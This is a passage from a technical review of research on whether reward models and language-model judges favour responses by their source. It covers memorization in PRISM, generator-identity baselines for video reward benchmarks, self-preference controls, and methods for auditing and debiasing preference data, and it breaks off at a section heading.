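Here p is the probability that the reward model gives to the response the user preferred. If p averages 0.95 when a pair is in the training data and 0.90 when it isn't, M is 0.05, and training on that pair made little difference. If the averages are 0.85 and 0.35, M is 0.50. Without the pair in its training data, the reward model would usually favour the wrong response, so it must have learned something specific to that pair.

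To estimate M, the team trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of the data. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. The team kept each user's pairs together so that a reward model couldn't learn a user's taste from one conversation and apply it to another that was supposed to be unseen.

One of the two datasets, PRISM, has pairs of responses from different models and pairs from the same model, and the same people judged both kinds. It contains 8,000 conversations by about 1,400 people from 38 countries. After the opening message, a user sees up to four responses from a pool of 21 models and rates each from 1 to 100. The model with the highest-rated response then writes both competing responses in every later turn. In the other dataset, Community Alignment, a single Llama model wrote all the responses.

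#### How much model identity contributes

Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by features such as length, politeness, flattery, the user's background and, for PRISM, which models had written the responses. They used a small neural network to predict the reward model's success on each pair from these features. *SHAP values* divide each prediction among the features by estimating how far each one pushed it above or below the average. The table gives the average size of that push for the three most important feature groups in PRISM. The last column gives the share of the variation in M that each group can explain alone.

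| Group of features | Push on success with seen pairs | Push on success with unseen pairs | Push on M | Variation in M explained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2% |
| Gap between the user's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 21% |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1% |

Model identity had the largest effect in all three columns. The reward models never received the names of the models that wrote the text, so they could detect the source only from the text itself.

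The reward models mostly ranked the sources as the users did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.81 and 0.85. But when a user preferred a response from a generally unpopular model, the reward models did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on unseen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models linked each model's style to users' preferences and memorized the exceptions.

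This is close to what the Bradley-Terry example predicts when source and quality conflict. A user with unusual taste, or a weak model that gives an unusually good answer, is then likely to lose out.

#### Reasons for caution

A feature can have the largest SHAP effect on M yet explain only 2% of the variation by itself, as the last column shows, because SHAP values describe a prediction that uses all the features at once. Model identity alone is a better predictor of success, explaining 27% of the variation for seen pairs and 12% for unseen ones. The evidence that reward models respond to the source is therefore stronger than the evidence that the source explains what they memorize.

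Even that effect may come partly from PRISM's design. The identity features also record whether the same model wrote both responses, which is true of every pair after the first turn. The reward models did markedly worse on these pairs, especially during training. Two responses from one model are usually more alike, so they would be harder to rank even for a reward model that scored only quality.

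Reward models can also learn without a difference in source. Their accuracy on unseen users was 69% on Community Alignment and 63% on PRISM, though Community Alignment has more than twice as many pairs, which probably helped. Both figures were slightly higher after one pass through the data, but the team trained for three to study memorization.

The reward models had only one billion parameters, but a repeat with three billion gave nearly the same ranking of features. Each pair was missing from only five subsets, so the individual estimates are noisy. Verhoeven and colleagues present their results as associations because they never changed a response's source while keeping everything else the same.

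### Video labels that need no video

The unseen pairs in PRISM came from new users but the same 21 models. A preference for particular sources might do more harm when a reward model scores output from a source missing from its training data. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about this from reward models for generated video, which are usually trained and tested on people's choices between clips from different generators.

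They first measured how well the source alone predicts the labels. Their predictor uses only the identities of the two generators, not the videos, and picks the clip from the generator that won more often against the other in the rest of the data. The table compares this predictor with two trained reward models on the same pairs.

| Benchmark | Number of generators | Generator identity alone | VideoReward | UnifiedReward-2.0-8B |
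|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.5% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 63.3% |

Generator identity beat VideoReward on all three benchmarks. UnifiedReward did clearly better than the predictor on only one.

The labels may be correct, since some generators make much better videos than others. In VideoGen-RewardBench, their win rates range from 17% to 81%. But a reward model could score 74% to 78% on these benchmarks by recognising generators, so a score in that range is weak evidence that it can judge a video.

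The same baseline would be easy to calculate for text. It is 100% by design for the *More is Less* pairs with GPT-4o's responses, and 50% for pairs written by a single model.

Li and colleagues also checked whether VideoReward's preferences depend on the generators in its training data. The percentages below are the share of VBench-2.0 comparisons that each generator wins.

| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Wins according to people | Wins according to VideoReward |
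|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes, in other versions | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% |

VideoReward overrated both familiar generators and underrated both unfamiliar ones. CogVideo's 40.9% is also close to its 44.8% win rate in the training data, as would happen if VideoReward had learned to score CogVideo's videos by how often they won in training. But with only four generators, a pattern like this would arise by chance one time in eight.

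A separate test held source constant. The team cut each video into six segments, reordered them, and asked human raters and nine reward models whether the original or the reordered version was better. The human raters always preferred the original, but the best reward model, VideoReward, did so only 60.8% of the time. Several models that were good at telling strong generators from weak ones scored at or below chance on this test.

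The video results show how much a source shortcut could inflate a benchmark score, but the effect may be a different size for chatbots. Text has no exact equivalent of a shuffled video, and a generator's visual style may be easier to recognise than a chatbot's prose.

### Measuring the style of a response

Developers don't always publish which models wrote a reward model's training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a measure that doesn't require this information. They compared how predictable a response is to one language model with how predictable it is to others, then checked whether the difference correlates with the reward.

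For a language model m, the calculation starts with the total surprise of a response y after a prompt h, divided by the length of the response in bytes. Bytes are used because language models split text into tokens differently. With a minus sign, a higher number means a more predictable response:

s_m = −(total surprise of y under model m) / (bytes in y)

A simple, formulaic response is predictable to every model. To leave only what is particular to model m, the team subtracts the median score from the other models in the comparison:

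Δs_m = s_m − median of the other models' scores

Suppose a response is 400 bytes long and has a total surprise of 120 nats under Qwen. Its score is −120/400 = −0.30. If its median score under the other models is −0.35, then Δs is +0.05, and the response is more typical of Qwen than of the others.

Fein and colleagues calculated Δs for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 responses by 24 language models to WildChat prompts. Five reward models scored the same responses. The researchers used Spearman correlation to measure how closely the ranking by reward matched the ranking by Δs.

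Averaged over the ten language models, the size of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model. Some individual correlations were larger. The columns are the five reward models, with the names that Fein and colleagues use:

| Style of | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
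| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |

Squaring a correlation roughly gives the share of variation in reward ranks that it accounts for. A typical correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1%, and the largest, 0.37, for about 14%. The correlations persisted after several changes to the method, such as using a mean instead of a median or leaving some models out of the comparison.

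#### Style or quality?

All five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B. They may reward its style, or responses that resemble its writing may be better. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, which belongs to the same family, the correlations were all negative, some only slightly. This suggests that quality is part of the explanation, because a shared family style should have pushed the correlations for both models in the same direction. Fein and colleagues report no control for quality.

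Quality can't easily explain the row for Llama-2-7B. All four reward models scored the same responses, but the older DeBERTa model gave higher scores to those typical of Llama-2-7B, and the three Skywork models gave them lower scores. These scores can't all be accurate measures of quality. DeBERTa's may well be the inaccurate ones, since it got only 26% on a standard reward-model test where the Skywork models got 70% to 89%. But something in the text must still have raised DeBERTa's scores, and style is a reasonable candidate.

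The reward models didn't consistently favour the language model they were built from. Skywork-Llama-8B, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B, favoured that model's style, with a correlation of 0.19. But Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a correlation of −0.05 with its own base family member, Qwen3-0.6B, and Skywork-Qwen-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with Qwen3-8B. Fein and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models rank responses from their own lineage slightly higher on average. Any such preference seems to be weaker than the shared preference for Qwen2.5-7B.

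#### What the correlation leaves out

Δs measures how closely a response resembles a model's writing, which doesn't establish that the model wrote it. One chatbot's response can be typical of another, especially if the first learned from the second's output. The method also can't cover models whose developers don't reveal token probabilities. Fein and colleagues think reward models may also respond to the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but they could not test this.

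Pooling all the prompts can also make reward correlate with Qwen-like style, even if style makes no difference between two answers to the same question. This would happen if, for example, coding questions received high rewards whatever the answer, and answers to them were especially predictable to Qwen. In the earlier notation, the pooled correlation includes a(h), which cancels within a pair.

Fein and colleagues report that one published correction for length bias brought the correlation with length close to zero over all prompts, but left a larger correlation among responses to the same prompt. They don't report the style correlations within prompts, which are the ones that would affect a choice between responses.

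Linear classifiers trained on the reward models' activations could distinguish styles with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.85, so the activations contain information about style. As with the classifier in *More is Less*, this doesn't show that the reward depends on that information.

### Changing the history instead of the responses

All the text experiments compare text from different models. A reward model that can tell GPT-4o from Llama might score human writing quite differently, since a person's typos and short sentences also look like lower quality. The experiments vary the source of the responses being scored, but none changes the source of an earlier turn while keeping those responses fixed. They therefore don't measure how a switch from human to model text earlier in the conversation affects reward.

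PRISM comes close, because its later turns have a history, but the same model writes the assistant's earlier turns and both new responses. If a reward model gave a bonus to responses that match the history, both would receive it and it would cancel out.

Verhoeven and colleagues report one result about who wrote the user's side. On Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in their English proficiency or their topics, so the cause is unclear. All of these users were people, and the result concerns accuracy rather than the level of reward. Still, it suggests that a reward model trained on one group of users may work less well on another, which could matter when a simulated user replaces a real one.

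A direct test needs two histories, h₁ and h₂, which differ only in the source of an earlier assistant turn, and two fixed responses, y₁ and y₂. The effect of the history on the comparison is

E = [r(h₁, y₁) − r(h₁, y₂)] − [r(h₂, y₁) − r(h₂, y₂)]

As before, a(h) cancels inside each bracket. Here b(y) also cancels between the brackets, leaving only m, the fit between history and response. In the earlier basil example, the casual reply scored 0.3 higher than the other reply after casual assistant turns and 0.9 lower after tidy ones, so E is 1.2. That is twice the invented bonus of 0.6, because the bonus moves from one reply to the other when the style of the history changes. If the style of the history didn't affect the reward model's scores, E would be zero.

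The prefill experiment with 198 conversations has suitable histories, with one assistant turn either kept or replaced. But many of the replacements also changed what the assistant said, which should affect a reward model's scores. A cleaner version would have a model reword a person's turn without changing its content. People would also need to judge the same four combinations of history and response, since they too may prefer a reply that keeps to the tone of the conversation.

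## Whether judges favour generated or human-written text

A model can use source as a shortcut for predicting the preference label only if human-written and generated responses win at different rates. Which kind wins more often may depend on the judge. Developers can prompt a language model to pick the better text, use a trained reward model's scores, or ask people, and a result for one kind of judge may not hold for another.

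### Language models comparing summaries

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters choose between a human-written and a generated summary of the same article. They used 562 articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum whose human summaries were 95 to 105 words long, and asked five of the nine models to write summaries of about 100 words. Matching the lengths removes length as a reason to prefer generated text.

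Each judge saw each pair in both orders. Choosing the same summary both times counted as a preference, and choosing the same position both times counted as a tie. The team collected more than 94,000 judgements of 6,744 generated summaries.

The judges rarely chose the human summary. Every judge except the smallest, the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, preferred generated summaries more strongly when the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases. Fang and colleagues measured this overlap as the average of four standard scores, where 1 means complete overlap. When the overlap was above 0.5, the Mistral judge preferred the generated summary less than 25% of the time, and most of the other judges also stopped preferring the generated summary well before the overlap reached 1.

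Part of that pattern is expected. When two summaries are nearly identical, a judge has little reason to prefer either, so their order decides the choice more often, whichever kind of text the judge favours. The high-overlap summaries were also made differently. Ordinary summaries never scored above 0.55 for overlap, so the researchers had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping their long phrases. The "generated" text in these high-overlap summaries is therefore largely human-written.

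The direction of the preference is harder to dismiss, because Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as the other judges even though no Qwen model wrote any of the summaries. It can't have been favouring its own text or its family's. Fang and colleagues suggest that generated text may carry a shared stylistic marker, and they cite a finding by Laurito and colleagues (2024) that language models often favour one another's output over human writing.

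The generated summaries may also have been better than the human ones. Nobody rated their quality independently, and only the models were told to capture the main points in about 100 words, because the human summaries already existed. However, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge favoured even the summaries by the one-billion-parameter Gemma, which does not write especially well.

### Recognition, familiarity or quality

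Researchers first studied a narrower bias, *self-preference*, in which a judge favours its own text. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more, which suggested that recognition might cause the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a different explanation, by Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who connected self-preference to perplexity. On this account, a judge favours text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it.

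Recognising its own writing gives a judge no reason to prefer another model's summary to a person's, but familiarity does, because generated text is usually more predictable than human text. Familiarity therefore fits the summary study better, although Fang and colleagues measured overlap with the human summary, not how predictable each summary was to the judge.

An alternative to both explanations is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to remove this effect by taking the score a judge gives its own response and subtracting a "gold" score, a proxy for the response's true quality. If a judge gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and the gold score is 7, only the extra point counts as bias.

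Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still isn't enough. A judge that couldn't answer a question correctly may also be bad at recognising the correct answer, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer out of confusion. To measure the confusion, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If s(A, B) is the probability that the judge votes for A over B, the self-preference on one question is

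s(own inferior answer, better answer) − s(another model's inferior answer, better answer)

The second term involves none of the judge's own text, so it cannot reflect self-preference. The table shows the average of the first term and the average difference for some of the tests.

| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
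| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The remainder varied widely between judges. Some still had a large preference for their own answers, while others favoured their own inferior answers less than they favoured other models'. Larger models tended to have more remaining self-preference.

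The GPT-4 rows come from a repeat of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, so the best-known evidence for self-preference is among the evidence that holds up worst. But labelling two summaries "inferior" matches their quality only roughly. GPT-5 rated both worse than the same rival summary, and one may be much worse than the other.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that an apparent self-preference mostly disappeared after statistical controls. Ten models rated their own and one another's selections. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections by the largest margin, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. After controlling for differences in how highly the judges rated each model's selections, the researchers found no significant self-preference on any measure, though the judges varied considerably.

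These controls don't settle whether judges favour generated text over human writing. If a judge adds the same bonus to every generated answer, the bonus cancels out in Roytburg and colleagues' test, because both the judge's own answer and the other model's answer receive it. A judge can therefore have no self-preference and still favour generated text. Testing for this would require human and generated texts that independent readers consider equally good.

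### What reward models give human writing

Researchers have scored human-written and generated text directly with reward models, mostly in the hope of using the models as detectors. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) compared the scores that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, without further training, gave to the two kinds of text. For stories by GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.93, meaning that the generated story scored higher in about 93% of random pairs. The average across stories, news and biomedical text was 0.79. Three other reward models also scored generated stories higher.

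Lee and colleagues' explanation is that developers train chatbots, but not people, to earn high rewards, so generated text should score higher even if the reward model learned nothing about source. They then deliberately trained the reward model to prefer ChatGPT's answers to human ones, which made it a better detector. SPIN uses the opposite labels, with human answers preferred to generated ones.

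Newer reward models have a weaker and less consistent preference. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored human texts and texts by four older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In the table, a number above 0.5 means that generated text tends to score higher than human text, and a number below 0.5 means the reverse.

| Reward model | Paper abstracts | News | Stories | Reviews | Average |
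|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| GRM, based on Gemma 2 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| GRM, based on Llama 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Both GRM models favoured generated text for stories but human text for reviews, so their averages near 0.5 don't show indifference to source. Three versions of the more recent Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged between 0.63 and 0.71 over the same four kinds of text. In a separate task, where most of the human texts had been paraphrased, perturbed or mixed with other text, their averages fell to between 0.31 and 0.39. The reversal is odd because the other reward models moved the opposite way, and Liu and colleagues don't explain it.

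The same paper tests DPO's implicit reward, with a chatbot as the trained model and its own base model as the reference. Averaged over the four kinds of text, this reward separated generated from human text with an AUROC of 0.98 for a one-billion-parameter Llama and 0.76 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Post-training had thus made other chatbots' text more probable relative to human text. This may not all be a learned preference, because post-training also includes imitation of example answers, and those examples may resemble other chatbots' writing.

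*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing reward models tend to favour generated stories over human ones. In its benchmark, a reward model has to pick the best of four stories, with labels that people checked. Four of the eight trained reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, the lowest at 14.9%. Something is pulling these models towards the wrong story, but it can't always be a preference for generated text, because most of the 1,133 sets contain only generated stories.

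Xia and colleagues mention as a preliminary finding that when they trained a reward model on pairs of human-written and generated stories, training converged quickly and the result was poor. They attribute this to the large gap in quality and to surface differences in the text. One would expect this result from the shortcut if the two sides were perfectly separable, and in this case one side is real human writing.

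None of this evidence covers ordinary chat. There appears to be no published work that uses current reward models to score human and generated replies to the same message and separately checks which reply is better. Stories and reviews are a poor substitute because a volunteer's two-line answer differs from a chatbot's reply in length and layout as well as in prose. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, bold text and exclamation marks among the features that reward models can favour, which suggests that they would favour the chatbot's reply, though by how much is unknown.

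### People who can and can't tell

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 native speakers of nine languages, all with experience of language models, to identify human-written text. In most of the tests they chose between one human and one generated text, and across all tests they were right 87.6% of the time on average. Ten annotators also gave preferences on six sets of Chinese, Russian and Arabic texts. They could choose the human text, a generated text, a second text generated with a prompt designed to make it more human-like, or none.

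People tended to prefer human text when they could identify it. Annotators of Chinese essays and answers from the question site Zhihu detected the source almost perfectly, and most preferred the human version. On Russian news, an annotator who identified every human text preferred human writing, while two less accurate annotators preferred generated text. For summaries and Arabic tweets, where detection was harder, annotators chose generated text at least two-thirds of the time.

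That last figure matches the two-thirds expected by chance, since two of the three texts on offer were generated. Human text won about half the choices overall, which is above the one-third expected by chance. The evidence that people lean towards human text they recognise is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lean towards generated text they don't recognise.

Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators have a social bias in favour of other people's writing. But texts that are easy to tell apart also differ more, and the human ones may be better. The annotators described the human essays as more coherent and sincere. They also didn't always prefer the text they recognised as human. On 100 emotional questions from Zhihu, three of four annotators preferred the generated answers, partly because some of the human ones were mean-spirited.

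A blind comparison avoids some of this difficulty because the judges aren't told who wrote each excerpt. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, and three language models imitated 50 well-known authors. The same 28 writers and 131 lay readers then judged the excerpts. The writers preferred the human excerpt 82.7% of the time when the models were only prompted, but preferred the generated excerpt 62% of the time after the models were fine-tuned on each author's complete works. Lay readers consistently preferred generated text.

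*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a similar split in earlier research, with lay readers often preferring generated texts and experts favouring human ones. The closest evidence for chat comes from *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), in which crowdworkers often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones in tasks that included continuing a dialogue. They said GPT-4's responses were longer, more elegant and more informative. Those who preferred the human response liked its brevity.

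### How a preference enters the labels

When each pair contains one human-written and one generated response, a reward model whose only input was the source would again learn the log-odds of the labellers' choices as its bonus. Trained on the expert writers' first set of choices, it would give human text a bonus of log(0.827/0.173) ≈ 1.56. Trained on their choices after the generator was fine-tuned, it would give generated text a bonus of log(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. Only the generator changed between the two sets, not the labellers, so a reward model trained on the first set would be out of date for the second.

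Pooling different kinds of text can hide such preferences. Suppose labellers choose the human text in 80% of 500 pairs of essays and in 35% of 500 pairs of summaries. Overall, they choose it 57.5% of the time, which looks almost balanced. A reward model that gives all human text the same bonus would learn one of about 0.30, which is too small for essays and has the wrong sign for summaries. A model that also uses the prompt could learn a bonus of 1.39 for essays and −0.62 for summaries.

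Labels from a language model can introduce the same problem without a human labeller. If a developer asks one of the judges in Fang and colleagues' study to label pairs of human and generated summaries, it will usually choose the generated ones. A developer can also decide in advance whether the human or generated text will be the chosen response. About 30,000 of the 100,000 training pairs in *StoryAlign* use a human story as the chosen response and a model's deliberately flawed rewrite as the rejected one. This assumes that the human story is better, which Xia and colleagues checked on 20 samples.

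In some preference datasets, such as HH-RLHF, models wrote every response, so the labels don't compare human with generated text. A reward model trained on these labels may still score human writing lower. If labellers prefer the longer and tidier of two generated replies, the reward model learns to favour length and tidiness, and it then gives a person's short, untidy reply a lower score. Checking how often each source wins in the training data wouldn't reveal this, because the data contains no human-written responses.

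## Removing the difference or controlling for it

The easiest way to begin an audit is to count how often each source wins, though this won't reveal every preference a reward model has for a source. The developer uses the counts from part of the dataset to predict the remaining labels from source alone, as researchers did for generated video. The accuracy of these predictions measures how well a reward model could do just by recognising the writer.

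The next step is to train a classifier on the responses without the conversation they answer, much as researchers did with hypotheses in natural language inference. Its accuracy will partly reflect real quality, because a reply can be incoherent even to someone who hasn't read the question. But if the classifier does about as well as predicting from source, and is right on mostly the same pairs, it has probably learned to recognise the sources.

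Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single habit, such as using bullet points, predicts the label. Suppose one source writes all the chosen responses and has the habit in a share p_c of them, while another writes all the rejected ones and has it in a share p_r. If the two write independently, the best guess from this habit alone is right with probability

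Acc = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

If bullet points appear in 70% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones, they correctly predict whether a response was chosen 70% of the time. The developer should repeat this calculation for each subject, because combining subjects can hide a difference. Suppose one source uses bullet points in 90% of its maths answers and 10% of its coding answers, and the other does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths and coding questions, both sources average 50% and the difference looks harmless, but within either subject bullet points correctly predict which source wrote an answer 90% of the time.

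### Crossing source with quality

The audit so far has examined only the data. To find out what the reward model does with it, the developer needs test pairs of responses whose quality has been judged separately, for example by a program that checks the answers or by several people rating them blind. Training labels that were assigned by source can't be used for this, because they always mark the response from the same source as better.

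The developer sorts these pairs into three groups and measures how often the reward model scores the better response higher. The percentages here are invented.

| Group | Where the better response comes from | Reward model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Source and quality agree | The source that usually wins in the training data | 92% |
| Source and quality conflict | The source that usually loses in the training data | 61% |
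| Source is constant | The same source as the worse response | 74% |

If all the pairs were equally difficult, a reward model that scored only quality would do equally well in every group, while one that scored only the source would get 100%, 0% and 50%. The gap between 92% and 61% suggests that the model favors the source that usually wins, although at 61% quality still usually outweighs source. The 74% shows how well the model ranks responses that come from the same source.

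Log-odds give a rough size for the preference. They are 2.44 for 92% and 0.45 for 61%. If the source adds a fixed amount in one group and subtracts the same amount in the other, that amount is half the gap, or 1.00, and quality accounts for the midpoint, 1.44. From quality alone, the model would be right on about 81% of these pairs. It was right on only 74% of the pairs with a constant source, so those pairs are probably harder, as they may have been in PRISM.

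The conflict group may also be harder, since a source that usually loses may win only narrowly when it does win. Matching the groups by how strongly the human raters agreed would remove some of this difference. The conflict group also tends to be small, and with 100 pairs, the 95% interval around 61% runs from about 51% to 71%. An overall average could easily hide the problem. If source and quality agree in four out of five pairs with two sources, the model's accuracy across all pairs with two sources is 86%.

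The audit should include responses by the model that the reward model was built from. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer such responses, and that the preference remained when they compared only reward models with the same training data.

This audit covers the source of whole responses. A handoff within the conversation requires the separate test, which uses two fixed responses and two histories that differ only in the source of an earlier turn.

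### Changing the data

If the same source writes both responses in a pair, the source can't predict which one is labeled better. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues got their safest chatbots by training on such pairs. But someone still has to judge which response is better, which is harder when the two are alike. If the source can't solve a problem, neither response will contain a good answer. The source's habits can also still predict the label, for example if its longer responses usually win.

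Balancing keeps several sources but makes each one win as often as it loses. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, source A won 900 times. If each of those pairs gets a weight of 1/9, the source no longer predicts the label, while the quality cue still points to the chosen response in 70% of the weighted data. The weighting reduces precision to about that of 360 equally weighted pairs.

Balancing also magnifies labelling mistakes. Suppose source A's response really is better in 900 of the 1,000 pairs, and the judges mislabel a random 5%. B then wins 140 pairs, but 45 of those wins, nearly a third, are mistakes. After balancing, those 140 pairs count as much as A's 860 wins.

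A less strict approach is to draw responses from many models. Curci and colleagues prove that a stylistic habit stops predicting the label if the judge looks only at quality and the habit is unrelated to quality across the pool. If better models tend to write longer answers, a larger pool won't stop length from predicting the label.

They also tested the effect of the sources directly. They first used a preference dataset made for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. Training on it raised the model's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 percentage points. They then replaced the responses with ones from a fixed pair of related models, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen. Across several such pairs, the average fell by 0.14 points. The two kinds of dataset differ in their labelling as well as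 in their number of sources, so the gap can't be attributed to diversity alone. But adding more generators without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained.

Another option is to have one model rewrite both responses. Rewriting only one would create a new shortcut, because the rewriter leaves traces of its own. In the prefill experiments, rephrasing made Claude models more likely to disown inserted text.

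*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on rewriting both sides. To test whether jargon raises a reward model's scores, for example, they have a language model rewrite a response with more jargon, then rewrite that version in plain language. They compare only the two rewrites, so both sides carry the rewriter's traces. They use this procedure, called RATE, for measurement and don't test whether it hides the original source.

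Rewriting responses to clean training data can make their labels wrong, because a capable rewriter may correct the mistake that made one response worse. The rewriter may also leave the order of ideas and the choice of examples unchanged, which can be enough to identify the source. Training one source to imitate the other has similar limits. TRACER's simulated customers fooled human judges, but their wording became more predictable.

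Removing hidden metadata takes little work and is worth doing first. The developer inspects the exact text that reaches the model and deletes anything the writer didn't intend as content, such as the message IDs that Inspect added to GPT-5.2's turns. Differences in style remain, and a carelessly written filter could delete symbols that matter in code.

### Changing how the reward model learns

#### Giving less weight to fragile preferences

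*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the pairs unchanged and reduces the influence of those where the reward model seems to rely on surface features. Before training, simple rules produce versions of each chosen response with different formatting, wordiness or tone but the same main content. These *counterfactuals* show what score the response would have received if its surface alone had been different.

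During training, the method compares the chosen response's lead over the rejected one before and after each alteration. The sensitivity of a pair is

s = (average size of the change in the lead) + μ × (share of altered versions that lose)

where μ sets the penalty for losing. The pair's usual Bradley-Terry loss is then multiplied by the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose the chosen response leads by 0.9, one altered version leads by 0.7, and another trails by 0.1. The lead changes by 0.6 on average, and half the altered versions lose. If μ is 0.2, a value made up for this example, then s is 0.7 and the pair gets a weight of 0.3. A pair whose lead doesn't change keeps its full weight.

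The main test was RM-Bench, which measures whether a reward model can pick the better response when the differences are subtle and the styles vary. With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% overall and from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard pairs, where surface features are least reliable, but barely changed on the easy pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 54.4%.

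The weights need to be updated as the reward model trains. When Liu and colleagues calculated them just once, before training, overall accuracy was 66.4%, lower than with no weights. An untrained reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts yet, so its scores for the altered versions don't show which pairs will later lead it to learn them.

*DynaCF* tests surface features, not source. Its rules can change formatting and stock phrases, but probably not everything that distinguishes GPT-4o from a person. It also alters only the chosen response, so it could miss a reward model that gives the rejected one a lower score for its typos. If source perfectly separates the two responses in every pair, all the pairs may be about equally sensitive. Their weights would then fall together, and each pair would keep the same relative influence.

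#### Penalising the correlation

The method in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors* requires a list of suspect features. Ye and colleagues used length, variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o's ratings of each response for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. They first calculate how similar the two responses in a pair are:

K = Σ α_j exp(−d_j²/ω_j²)

Here d_j is the difference between the responses on feature j, ω_j sets how quickly similarity falls as that difference grows, and the weights α_j add up to one. K is 1 if the responses match on every feature and close to 0 if they differ widely on all of them. The loss for training is

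L = −log σ(r(h, y_c) − r(h, y_r) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ ρ_j²

where ρ_j is the correlation between the reward and feature j within a batch of training examples.

Subtracting λ₁K makes similar responses need a larger difference in score to reach the same loss, so training pushes harder on pairs that the suspect features can't explain. The effect is modest, since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, and at that value the push is about 5% stronger when the scores are equal. The last term penalises correlation directly. Correlations of 0.6 with length and 0.3 with sycophancy would add 0.45λ₂ to the loss.

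The finished reward model's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy were close to zero. It averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, another standard test, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same number of parameters. On RM-Bench, its overall score of 71.0% was the best among the models listed, but it scored 46.9% on the hard pairs, where the best of the other models scored 53.0%. The other models had different training data, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, a reward model can have almost no correlation with these shortcuts and remain fairly easy to mislead.

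Ye and colleagues didn't test source either, but a developer could add a detector's estimate of who wrote each response to the list of features. The choice of features needs care because a reward should correlate with helpfulness, and penalising that correlation may remove some of what the reward model is meant to learn.

#### Adding counterexamples

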